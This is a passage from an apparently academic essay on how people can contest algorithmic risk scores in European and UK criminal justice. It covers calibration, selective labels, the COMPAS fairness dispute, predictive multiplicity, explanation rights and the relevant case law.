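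The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for law enforcement tools and the second is for AI in products such as machinery. Until 2 December 2027, someone who wants to challenge a high-risk police tool cannot rely on Article 14.

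### The United Kingdom since 2025

The United Kingdom put the Directive's rules into its Data Protection Act 2018 before it left the EU. The police could make a solely automated decision with serious consequences only if the law required or authorised it. They had to tell the person, who then had a month to ask for a review or a new decision. The police had another month to reply. The regulator's guidance from that time, the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, requires the reviewer to look at all the available data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. It also describes solely automated decisions that harm someone as rare in law enforcement.

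The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced these rules, and the new sections came fully into force on 5 February 2026 (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so adding a token signature should no longer change whether it counts as one. But law enforcement agencies can also make such decisions in more circumstances than before, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*. The old restriction survives mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, where the agency still needs a legal basis or the person's explicit consent.

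In return, the agency must normally tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. As written, these safeguards are stronger than Article 11, which mentions only human intervention.

Section 50C of the amended Act, however, lets an agency replace all of these safeguards with a later human review if certain public interest reasons require it. The agency must reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that this must happen "as soon as reasonably practicable" and that the GDPR contains nothing similar.

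This helps people who would not have known they could ask for a review, because the agency must carry one out anyway. It also lets the police keep an investigation secret. But a reviewer who cannot speak to the person may miss facts that only that person could provide. Suppose software links a man to a drug gang because his phone was near several deliveries, and the police decide to watch him. An officer later reviews the case, finds that the phone was there and is registered in the man's name, and confirms the decision. Because nobody has asked the man, the officer does not learn that he gave the phone to his brother in March.

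## How could a reviewer show that a risk score is wrong?

The man whose phone was near the drug deliveries could have proved the police wrong, because he had given the phone to his brother, who could confirm it. A risk score is harder to dispute because it concerns something that has not happened yet. Lasagni and Contissa wrote that "few objective criteria" exist for checking such assessments. If they are right, the review of a risk score fails the second of the five conditions for an effective remedy, which requires a standard for showing an error.

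### One appellant and 140 cases

A single outcome can refute a risk estimate only if the estimate is 0% or 100%. Suppose a probation tool gives a man a 20% chance of reoffending within two years, and he burgles a shop after eight months. The burglary does not refute the estimate, because the estimate implies that about one in five people with his score will reoffend. Two years without an offence would not have confirmed it either.

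The burglary is some evidence that the score was too low, but no court would overturn a decision on evidence this weak. If the true rate for people like him is 30%, a new offence was 1.5 times as likely as the tool's estimate of 20%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally plausible should now put the odds at 60 to 40 in favour of 30%. If he had not reoffended, they should have put the odds at about 53 to 47 in favour of 20%.

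With enough people, the evidence becomes much stronger. An analyst can collect everyone to whom the tool gave 20%, count how many reoffended, and ask whether chance could explain the difference from 20%. The number of people she needs is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the tool's figure and p₁ is the true rate. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.3, the answer is 137, or about 140 cases. Among 140 people, the tool expects 28 to reoffend, while the true rate would produce about 42. She would reject the tool's figure if she counted 38 or more.

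A defendant would usually allege the opposite, that the tool gives a risk of 30% when the true rate is 20%. Showing this takes slightly more cases, about 150. Smaller errors take many more cases to detect. If the tool gives a risk of 20% and the true rate is 25%, a reviewer needs about 530 cases.

The appellant's own case is a single example, and he usually has to argue it before anyone knows whether the predicted outcome will occur. He could rely on other people's cases, but he would need records that the authority holds and a statistician to analyse them.

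### Calibration

The analyst was testing calibration, which means that among people given a risk of 30%, about 30% go on to have the predicted outcome. This is the closest thing to a standard of correctness for a risk score. However, in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk assessment tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that very few validation studies report calibration.

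Most studies instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a person picked at random from those who reoffended had a higher score than a person picked at random from those who did not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, in which AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. At 0.7, ignoring ties, a tool ranks three in ten of these pairs the wrong way round. The AUC only measures ranking, so it would stay the same if a tool overstated everyone's risk by half.

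Good calibration does not guarantee that a score suits the person who receives it. A tool that gave every defendant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose a tool gives 100 people a risk of 30%, and 30 of them reoffend. With more information, someone might have divided them into 50 people with a risk of 10% and 50 with a risk of 50%. The tool would still be calibrated, because 5 people from the lower-risk group and 25 from the higher-risk group make 30. A man in the lower-risk group has a reasonable grievance, but to prove it he needs to know which characteristic separates the groups and have data on how much it affects risk.

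Some scores, such as COMPAS deciles, are not probabilities. A lawyer who wants to argue that a decile score of 8 is too high in the calibration sense first has to find out how often people with that score reoffend and what the court took the score to mean.

### Arrests in place of offences

Even with thousands of cases, an analyst knows only whom the police arrested or the courts convicted, not who reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people whom researchers count as not reoffending therefore probably did reoffend. Police can also mistakenly arrest someone who did nothing, and that person then counts as a reoffender.

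The difference between predicting arrests and predicting crimes matters most when the police catch some people more often than others. Suppose two men each have a 50% chance of committing another burglary. One lives in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood where the police arrest 40% of burglars, and the other lives where they arrest 20%. Their chances of being arrested for a new burglary are 20% and 10%. A tool that gave them these figures would be perfectly calibrated for arrests, but it would rate the first man as twice as dangerous as the second even though both are equally likely to commit another burglary.

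If the first man appeals, the reviewer has to decide what the score is supposed to measure. The score is correct as a prediction of arrest, but it treats him unfairly if it is meant to predict crime. To show the difference, he would need figures on undetected burglaries, which are inherently hard to get. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court hearings, since a court knows who failed to appear.

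### People who never get the chance to offend

Detention removes the evidence that would show whether it was necessary. If a judge jails a woman because of her high score, she cannot commit the predicted burglary. She may have been a false positive, someone who would have caused no trouble if released, but neither she nor the judge will ever know. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the outcome, or label, is known only for people the judge released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main example and describes the earlier decisions as censoring the outcomes that the tools are designed to predict.

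The missing outcomes also weaken tests of the tool as a whole. Suppose a county's tool rates 100 defendants as high-risk. The judges detain 70 and release 30, and the police arrest 12 of those 30 (40%) before trial. The arrest rate for all 100, had they all been released, could be as low as 12%, if none of the 70 detained would have been arrested, or as high as 82%, if all of them would have been. These data are compatible with both a 60% and a 20% chance of arrest for the tool's high-risk group.

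The data alone only partly determine a tool's performance, so analysts narrow the range of possible values by making assumptions. The simplest is that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate a tool's performance if this assumption holds and judges release at least some defendants of every recorded type.

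The assumption is doubtful because a judge sees things that the database does not contain. She may have detained a man because he threatened a witness in the corridor, and if so, he was probably more dangerous than his record suggested. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) allows for this by calculating bounds instead of a single figure. In the county above, an analyst might assume that detained people were at least as likely to be arrested as released people, but no more than twice as likely. The rate for all 100 would then lie between 40% and 68%. That is enough to reject the claimed 20%, but the opposing lawyer can attack the analyst's assumption.

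### Where high risk begins

An appellant may accept his estimated chance of offending but object to the label attached to it, such as "high risk". He can check whether staff applied the right cut-off, but the cut-off itself can't be true or false, because it expresses a preference about which mistakes to risk. Lowering it flags more people who would not have offended, while raising it misses more people who go on to offend.

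If an authority thinks that failing to flag someone who reoffends is k times as bad as flagging someone who does not, it should flag anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + k). Chouldechova mentions estimates of k from 2.6 to more than 15. The cut-off would be about 28% at 2.6 and about 6% at 15. Two authorities could therefore agree that a man has a 20% risk of reoffending, but the one using the first cut-off would classify him as low-risk and the one using the second would classify him as high-risk.

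He might persuade a legislature that 6% is too low, or a court that a law does not permit it. But an official reviewing his case has no standard for judging that figure.

### The COMPAS dispute

Reviewers can also find that two accurate statistics support opposite conclusions. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they reoffended within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

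Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because black and white defendants with that rating reoffended at about the same rate. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Flores and colleagues made a closely related defense of the tool, arguing that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides had described COMPAS correctly. Her explanation is an identity, an equation that holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

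FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols refer to one group of people at a time:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated high-risk who reoffend
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk

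If a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4, and it is applied to 1,000 people from a group with a base rate of 50%, it rates 300 of the 500 who reoffend as high-risk. These 300 make up 60% of everyone rated high-risk, so the tool must rate 500 people high-risk in total, including 200 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 40%.

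Suppose a second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 30%, and the tool rates 180 of its 300 reoffenders as high-risk. For 60% of the high-risk ratings to be correct, there must be 300 of them, including 120 for non-reoffenders. The group has 700 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is only 17%. The tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its high-risk ratings are correct equally often, but a non-reoffender in the first group is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk.

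In the Broward data, the rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. As long as these rates differ, no imperfect tool can have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups. Critics of ProPublica objected that it counted every score above 4 as high-risk and suggested a cut-off of 7, but Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance there too. The defendants' records did not fully explain the imbalance. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of white defendants of scoring above 4, and still 1.72 times after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

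A developer can choose which of the three rates to equalise, but the choice involves a trade-off. To give black defendants the same false positive rate as white ones while keeping the PPV equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. The share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend would then differ between the groups.

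An individual appellant can do little with any of this. Suppose a black defendant argues that people like him who would not reoffend are too often rated high-risk. The prosecutor answers that white defendants with the same rating reoffend just as often. Both statements may be true, and the reviewer would have to choose between two ideas of fairness before deciding whether there was an error. Even if she adopts the defendant's idea, he cannot show that he would not have reoffended. The base rates are also uncertain, because they count arrests. Chouldechova warns that the comparisons may mislead if the police catch offenders from one group more often.

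### Models that are equally good and disagree

Two tools can be equally accurate and still disagree about a particular person. If each is right about 700 out of 1,000 people, they may make the same 300 mistakes and agree about everyone, or they may make entirely different mistakes and disagree about 600 people. Researchers call such conflicts predictive multiplicity.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found in real recidivism data that competing models could give "wildly conflicting predictions". *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the idea to tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no, and showed that nearly equally good models can assign the same person substantially different risks.

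But the problem may be less severe in practice than these results suggest. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied data from a tool that had been in use for more than 15 years. They built many models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, then calculated how much such models could disagree in the worst case. The models agreed much more often than in that worst case. However, the result comes from only one system, and people for whom the models give conflicting predictions still have a complaint.

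If a prisoner's expert builds a second model that is just as accurate as the first but rates him medium instead of high, this shows that the choice between medium and high was arbitrary in his case. It does not prove the official score wrong, because the prosecutor could probably find a third model that rates him high again. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the equally good models assigns. Under that rule, he would need to prove that one of the approved models gives him a lower score.

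If each model is well calibrated, the lowest of several estimates will be too low on average, so an authority that follows this rule would knowingly understate the risk of prisoners as a group. Resolving doubt in their favour may justify this, but whether it does is again a policy choice.

### Errors that someone can show

Some errors in a risk score are easier to show because evidence of them exists at the time of review. A reviewer can rule on these much as a judge rules on a disputed criminal record.

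| Complaint | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The tool used a wrong fact about me | Court files, fingerprints, a birth certificate |
| The software calculated the score wrongly | A second calculation with the correct formula |
| Nobody has tested the tool on people like me | The validation studies, or the lack of any |
| The tool's percentages are too high | Outcomes for enough people with the same score |
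| I am less dangerous than others with my score | Nothing available at the time of review |
| The cut-off for high risk is too low | No fact, since this is a choice of policy |

A wrong input is the easiest error to prove, and the person affected is often the best placed to notice it. The young shoplifter knows whether he missed a court hearing last year. A wrong formula is just as objective an error, but he would need the correct formula to compare it with. The error may also look plausible from outside, as OxRec's swapped formulas did for years.

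The third complaint shows only that a score is unproven, not that it is wrong. Relationships between risk factors and reoffending in one population may not hold in another, where people are older, say, or the police make more drug arrests. *Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024), a review of 126 papers, found that legal scholars repeatedly raise this concern. When Loomis challenged his COMPAS assessment, other jurisdictions had validated the tool but Wisconsin had not. *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) involved the same kind of doubt about assessment tools used on an Indigenous prisoner.

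A court can exclude a risk score if nobody has validated the tool for that use. Lasagni and Contissa describe a case in Washington, DC, about SAVRY, a tool that assesses the risk of violence in young people. In 2018 the court refused to admit the assessment because nobody had proved that this use of the tool met sound scientific criteria. It did not have to decide whether the young person was dangerous. But after excluding a score, the judge still has to estimate the risk some other way.

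Poor calibration is a system-wide error, but showing it can help an individual challenge his score. If he scored 30% and people with that score reoffend at a rate of 20%, the authority ought to read his score as 20%, and his lawyer doesn't have to show anything unusual about him. She needs the outcomes of at least 150 or so comparable people, though, and selective labels may leave the range of possible reoffending rates too wide to prove anything.

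The fifth complaint, and the one many defendants most want to make, is that the score leaves out facts in their favor. Suppose the shoplifter has found a job, stopped drinking and moved in with his aunt. The PSA uses none of these facts. His lawyer can prove them all, and a sensible judge may well give them weight. But neither can show how much they lower his risk, or that leaving them out made the score wrong, since many of the people in the data behind the PSA presumably also had jobs and relatives to live with. He could also point out that he turns 23 next month, and that the same arrest after his birthday would have given him a 4 instead of a 5. But the PSA uses his age at the time of the arrest, so the score was calculated correctly and his complaint is about how the tool uses age.

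### Testing judges and software on many cases

A defender of risk scores could reply that this standard is too strict, since nobody can verify a judge's forecast in a single case either, and courts have relied on such forecasts for centuries. Analysts can test whether a method of prediction works over many cases, and software may have an advantage here because it produces thousands of predictions in the same format. An analyst has nothing to count when a judge writes that she considers the risk "serious."

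Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, on bail decisions, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained their own algorithm to predict which defendants would misbehave before trial, which mostly meant missing a court date, and compared its choices with those of real judges. Bail suited the test because the law limited what the judges could consider. At sentencing, by contrast, a judge may imprison a low-risk offender because the crime deserves it, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may not have been based on a forecast.

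They still had to deal with selective labels. To do so, they relied on the courts' random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. For example, a lenient judge and a strict judge might each receive 1,000 cases, with the lenient judge releasing 900 people and the strict one 700. Because the cases are assigned at random, the two groups of defendants should be much alike. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 900, whose behaviour after release is known, and removes the 200 with the highest predicted risk according to the algorithm. She then compares the remaining 700 with the 700 whom the strict judge released, so she doesn't have to guess what any detained person would have done. If fewer of the algorithm's 700 misbehave, its selection was better than the strict judge's.

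This method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain, so Kleinberg and colleagues tested a range of assumptions about how much the judges had noticed that the data did not show. They estimated that the algorithm could have reduced misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing misconduct. The strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than starting with the riskiest. Judges also tended to be too hard on low-risk defendants facing serious charges and too easy on high-risk defendants facing minor ones.

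These are simulated gains for an algorithm that the researchers built themselves, so they do not show that COMPAS or the PSA does better than a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that later work is mixed. Rambachan used the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. It was less clear that replacing every judge's decision with the algorithm's would be an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the PSA itself and found that its recommendations produced more false positives for new offences than judges did on their own.

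In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who could see a tool's recommendation. They compared the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with the estimated rate if the tool alone had chosen whom to release. They held the release rate fixed so that a judge would not look like a bad forecaster merely because she was lenient. When they overrode the tool, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have, and 10% did better.

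Experiments with ordinary people also suggest that unaided human forecasts are a poor standard for judging a risk score. Dressel and Farid found that laypeople predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges work under conditions closer to these, since they may never learn what happened to a defendant they released and cannot find out what a detained defendant would have done.

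### What remains of the claim

The phrase "few objective criteria" is too pessimistic about risk tools. Analysts can measure calibration and ranking, and they can partly overcome the problem of selective labels when cases are randomly assigned. The comparison with human judgement also weakens the claim as an objection to software in particular. Lasagni and Contissa would accept this, since they criticise judges' intuitive forecasts on the same grounds. A defendant who gets his score set aside may receive a judge's forecast that is harder to check.

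Aggregate testing gives an individual little basis for an appeal. If a tool beats most judges over 10,000 cases, a county has good reason to adopt it, but the result doesn't show which of those cases the tool got wrong. The same is true of good human judgement. Angelova and colleagues could tell that one judge in ten improved on the tool, but they could not have said which of those judges' overrides were right, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

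The claim therefore almost entirely holds for a complaint that the score is wrong about this particular person even though the inputs, formula and calibration are all sound. A reviewer may have good reasons to disagree with such a score but cannot demonstrate an error. The other complaints can meet the second condition for an effective remedy, provided that someone has kept the evidence. The shoplifter's lawyer could ask the county how many released defendants with a score of 5 were arrested again before trial. If the county has never counted them, she has only the points table and her client's statement that he has changed.

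## Can anyone find out why the system decided as it did?

The shoplifter's lawyer can at least see from the points table why her client scored 5. A lawyer whose client has a COMPAS score can see the answers that went into it and the resulting decile, but not how COMPAS calculated the decile from those answers. With a machine learning tool, even the developer may be unable to give her a short reason for the score. A remedy is effective only if the person can get the relevant information, and European courts have long treated the reasons for a decision as part of that information.

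### Why an appeal needs reasons

The link between reasons and appeals is clearest in the European Court of Human Rights' *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992). A military court convicted Hadjianastassiou, an air force captain, of giving a private company secrets about a guided missile he worked on. The appeal judges voted on a list of questions. They cleared him of handing over technical data from the air force's study but convicted him of passing on "general information" about the missile. When the president of the court read out the judgment in November 1985, he did not mention the questions.

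Hadjianastassiou had five days to appeal. He asked for the record the day after the judgment, and the registrar allegedly told him to wait. He therefore filed a single page alleging that the court had misapplied the law, but could not say how. The record reached him seven weeks after the judgment, too late to add to his appeal, and the Greek Court of Cassation rejected the appeal as too vague. The European Court of Human Rights held that his trial had been unfair because national courts must state their grounds clearly enough for the accused to make real use of a right of appeal.

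In *Moreira Ferreira v. Portugal (No. 2)* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights repeated that a court giving reasons need not answer every argument in detail, but must reply specifically to those that decide the outcome. Where a decision interferes with Convention rights, the Court also asks whether the reasons are "automatic or stereotypical".

Suppose a judge keeps a man in jail mainly because of his high risk score, and he argues that the tool counted a conviction that a higher court has since quashed. She has to answer him, so she needs to know whether it did. If she cannot find out, she can only repeat the score. Lasagni and Contissa worry that courts will do this, accepting an output as justified simply because a statistically precise system produced it.

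### Secrecy, missing records and complexity

People call a system a "black box" for at least three different reasons, which call for different cures.

COMPAS is opaque because its developer keeps the weights secret, as Loomis found in Wisconsin. If the company published them, a school pupil could follow the calculation. Winters, in *Layered Opacity*, blames public bodies as well as developers. Governments sign contracts with restrictive terms and withhold records as far as state law allows, and the agency using a tool often does not know how it works. Nothing technical prevents disclosure, and a legislature could forbid courts to use a tool whose weights are secret.

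In other cases the information does not exist. The Chicago police spent ten years and more than $3.8 million on models meant to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, as offender or victim. The scores began to appear in arrest reports as a justification for the arrest. According to Winters, the city's inspector general found that neither the police nor the RAND Corporation, the research organisation that worked with them, had evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the models. Even with a court order, a man arrested while version 3 was in use could not have obtained an evaluation of it.

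Complexity is mainly a problem of machine learning. HART, the Durham police tool, uses 33 factors, including age, criminal record and postcode, according to Lasagni and Contissa. It is a random forest, a model made of hundreds of decision trees. Programmers write instructions for growing the trees, and the software grows them from past cases. Each tree sorts a person through a series of questions and votes for a risk level, and the level with the most votes wins. An expert with the finished model could print all the trees and trace one man's path through each of them. But an earlier arrest might push him towards "high" in trees that have already sorted him as young, and make no difference in others, so no single number states what the arrest contributed. The source code would help even less, because it explains how the software learned and not the model it ended up with. (The CJEU's passenger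 data ruling excluded self-learning systems partly because of this opacity.)

In principle, the PSA and OxRec have none of these problems, since their formulas are public. Winters, who covers American developments up to 2020, says the tools in criminal justice rarely use complex machine learning and that some merely add up a few inputs. This somewhat weakens Lasagni and Contissa's argument, because they largely had machine learning in mind. Many of the tools courts use are opaque because of decisions about disclosure and record-keeping, which authorities could change.

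### Source code

Lawyers who want to understand a system often ask for its source code first. Lasagni and Contissa describe two disputes in education, a field where public authorities faced such requests early.

France used a system called Admission Post-Bac to enrol students at university. In 2016 the commission that advises on access to administrative documents supported releasing the system's code. Experts who read the code still could not reconstruct how the system reached its results, because the results also depended on data from other databases. They would have needed those data and a description of the tables and fields. In Italy, a court in Lazio ordered the education ministry in 2017 to hand over the code of software that assigned teachers to schools, but did not mention the input data or the structure of the databases.

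A line of code might add ten points if field 17 contains a 2. Without a description of the fields, a teacher cannot tell whether field 17 records a disability or the distance from her home.

A defendant who gets the code, his own data and the documentation can have an expert rerun his case. That would show whether staff had installed the formula wrongly, and might reveal a programming error. For a machine learning tool, he would also need the trained model. Someone has to pay the expert, and few people awaiting a bail hearing have the money or the time.

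### Factors and weights

Lasagni and Contissa think people should receive at least the data behind the decision, the factors that influenced it, the relative weight of each, and an explanation, preferably in words.

The PSA's table provides most of this. The shoplifter can see that his pending charge accounts for 3 of his 7 points. If the prosecutor dropped that charge before the arrest, his total should be 4 and his score should fall from 5 to 3. His lawyer knows to look first for a record that the charge was dropped.

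In a more complex model, a published weight may be an average that is accurate for almost no one. Suppose a missed court date raises the estimated risk by 12 percentage points for teenagers with a pending charge and not at all for people over 40. The published list might give the effect as 4 points. That figure is useful to an auditor studying how the tool treats people in general, but a 19-year-old defendant with a pending charge would wrongly conclude from it that his missed date hardly mattered.

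Disclosure can also help people cheat. Lasagni and Contissa give the example of software that detects tax evasion, where publishing the thresholds may encourage people to adjust their tax returns. The risk of cheating is a weak argument for hiding most criminal risk factors. Defendants can't change their age at first arrest, and it would be a good result if they attended court to keep their scores low. The argument is stronger for a questionnaire like the one behind COMPAS, since a defendant who knew the weights could adjust his answers.

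### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest changes to a person's data that would have led to a better result. An analyst can produce one without understanding the model, by changing an input, running the tool again and recording what happens.

Take an invented machine learning tool that gives a man a 34% chance of violent reoffending, where high risk begins at 30%. According to his file, he is 24, has two convictions, changed address three times last year and has no job. The analyst makes one change at a time:

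| Change to his data | Estimated risk | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | High |
| He has a job | 32% | High |
| He is 27 | 29% | Medium |
| He has one conviction | 29% | Medium |
| He changed address once | 28% | Medium |

The last row surprises him, because he moved only once. A clerk entered the new address wrongly and corrected it twice, and the database counted each entry as a move. With the right figure, he is in the medium group. Without the explanation, he would probably never have checked his address history, since few people expect it to matter at a bail hearing. Now he can dispute a specific fact, and a reviewer can settle the dispute with a tenancy agreement.

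He was lucky to get the whole table. If the authority had told him only that he would be medium-risk at 27, the explanation would have been true but useless to him. Somebody has to decide which changes to report, and a rule to report the smallest change is not enough, because there is no obvious way to compare three years of age with one conviction.

If he really had moved three times, the table would show that the moves put him in the high group, but not whether people who move often are more violent. He would need the outcome data used in the calibration tests to find that out.

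Counterfactuals can also provide evidence of discrimination, as Lasagni and Contissa hope, when a characteristic such as ethnicity determines the result and is one of the inputs. When a developer leaves ethnicity out, other data can take its place. Lasagni and Contissa recall that the American retailer Target estimated which customers were pregnant largely from their purchases. If a tool uses postcodes and not ethnicity, changing a man's ethnicity in the file will not change his score, even in a city where postcode largely reveals ethnicity.

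### Proof that everyone faced the same rules

Some experts would have authorities prove that they applied the same rules to everyone, which these experts call procedural regularity, instead of explaining individual results. Before using a tool, the authority publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that fixes the rules without revealing them. After each decision, it produces a mathematical proof that the output follows from the sealed rules and the person's data. An official who changed the rules for one defendant could not produce a valid proof, and the company could still keep the tool's weights secret.

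This would show a defendant that nobody had singled him out, but not why he got his score (an objection from critics cited by Lasagni and Contissa) or whether the rules were any good. With OxRec's swapped formulas, the first proof should have failed if the Dutch probation service had sealed the formula that the developers published. If the service had sealed the faulty version, every proof would have succeeded, because it applied the same wrong formulas to everyone.

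### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a leading judgment on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit too poor. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

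An Austrian court held in 2019 that she had not received enough information, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done its duty. She went back to court, where an expert listed what she would need, including the data about her, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

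The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The company must explain in plain language which data it used and how, however complicated the system is. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The court added that it might be sufficient to say how far different data would have changed the result, so a counterfactual explanation may meet the standard.

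A defendant might prefer the expert's version because his lawyer could check the calculation only with the formula, though a plain explanation would help him decide whether to object. The man with the three address changes didn't need the formula, but someone whose score came from a wrong formula would. The plain explanation that person received might be clear yet describe a calculation the system never made.

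Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. A judge who has the real formula can also check whether the explanation is true, probably with an expert's help, though the woman may have to rely on the judge's conclusion.

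The judgment concerns credit scores and, like part of *SCHUFA*, rests on a GDPR clause that the Law Enforcement Directive lacks. The part about trade secrets may be easier to use in a criminal case, because the CJEU based it partly on earlier case law on Article 47 of the Charter. But that part will not help against every kind of secrecy, since the Directive separately lets states restrict access to data to protect investigations.

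### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation covers police and probation tools. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so the right still applies when a human signs off on it.

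The person may receive little explanation. A police force could reply that the software rated him high-risk and that an officer considered this along with his record before deciding to monitor him. This reply would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the software rated him high-risk.

Article 86 also covers only decisions that the deployer takes. When a Dutch probation officer runs OxRec and a judge then orders detention, the probation service is the deployer but the judge decides, so on a literal reading the article might not apply. The CJEU closed much the same gap for credit scores in *SCHUFA*. A fixed points table like the PSA's may not count as artificial intelligence under the Act. Other EU or national laws can also restrict the right, and because the high-risk rules have been postponed until December 2027, it is uncertain whether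 anyone can rely on it before then.

### Juries and judges

A prosecutor could reply that criminal courts have never explained their decisions this fully. In many countries a jury can convict someone of murder without giving a reason. Lasagni and Contissa themselves call juries "human black boxes".

In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered how far a jury can leave its verdict unexplained. Taxquet stood trial with seven others over the murder of a former government minister and the attempted murder of the minister's partner. After more than two months of evidence, the jury received 32 questions. Four concerned Taxquet, and the jury answered yes to all of them. The questions were short and were worded the same for every defendant. He could not tell which evidence had persuaded the jury, or why it had treated the killing as premeditated.

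In Taxquet's case, the European Court of Human Rights held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Directions from the judge, precise questions and a right of appeal can help make up for the lack of reasons. The jury in the trial of Maurice Papon in France had answered 768 questions, and the Court was satisfied. Taxquet's jury was asked four vague questions about him, and he had no ordinary appeal, so the Court found his trial unfair. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), which concerned another Belgian jury verdict, the Court found no violation.

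A defendant therefore cannot win simply by showing that nobody can fully explain a model. The state cannot defend an unexplained score by pointing out that juries give no reasons, unless it offers safeguards comparable to those around a jury. The PSA's nine public factors are a little like the questions put to the jury in Papon, because the defendant can follow each answer to the result. A COMPAS decile with secret weights is closer to the four questions in Taxquet. The analogy is loose because a jury decides what happened in the past, after both sides have argued over the evidence.

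Judges who forecast danger are a better comparison because they do the same job as the software. They give reasons, but Lasagni and Contissa complain that few of them can be verified. The reasons may also not be the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues needed a statistical analysis to find that bail judges gave too much weight to the current charge. Anyone who demands a complete account of what caused a risk score is demanding more than judges provide.

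A judge's reasons are useful on appeal whether or not they are sincere. If she writes that she detained a man because he has no fixed address, his lawyer can produce a lease, and a higher court can hold her to what she wrote. If she cites only a risk score in the eighth decile, and the weights behind it are secret, his lawyer has nothing comparable to disprove.

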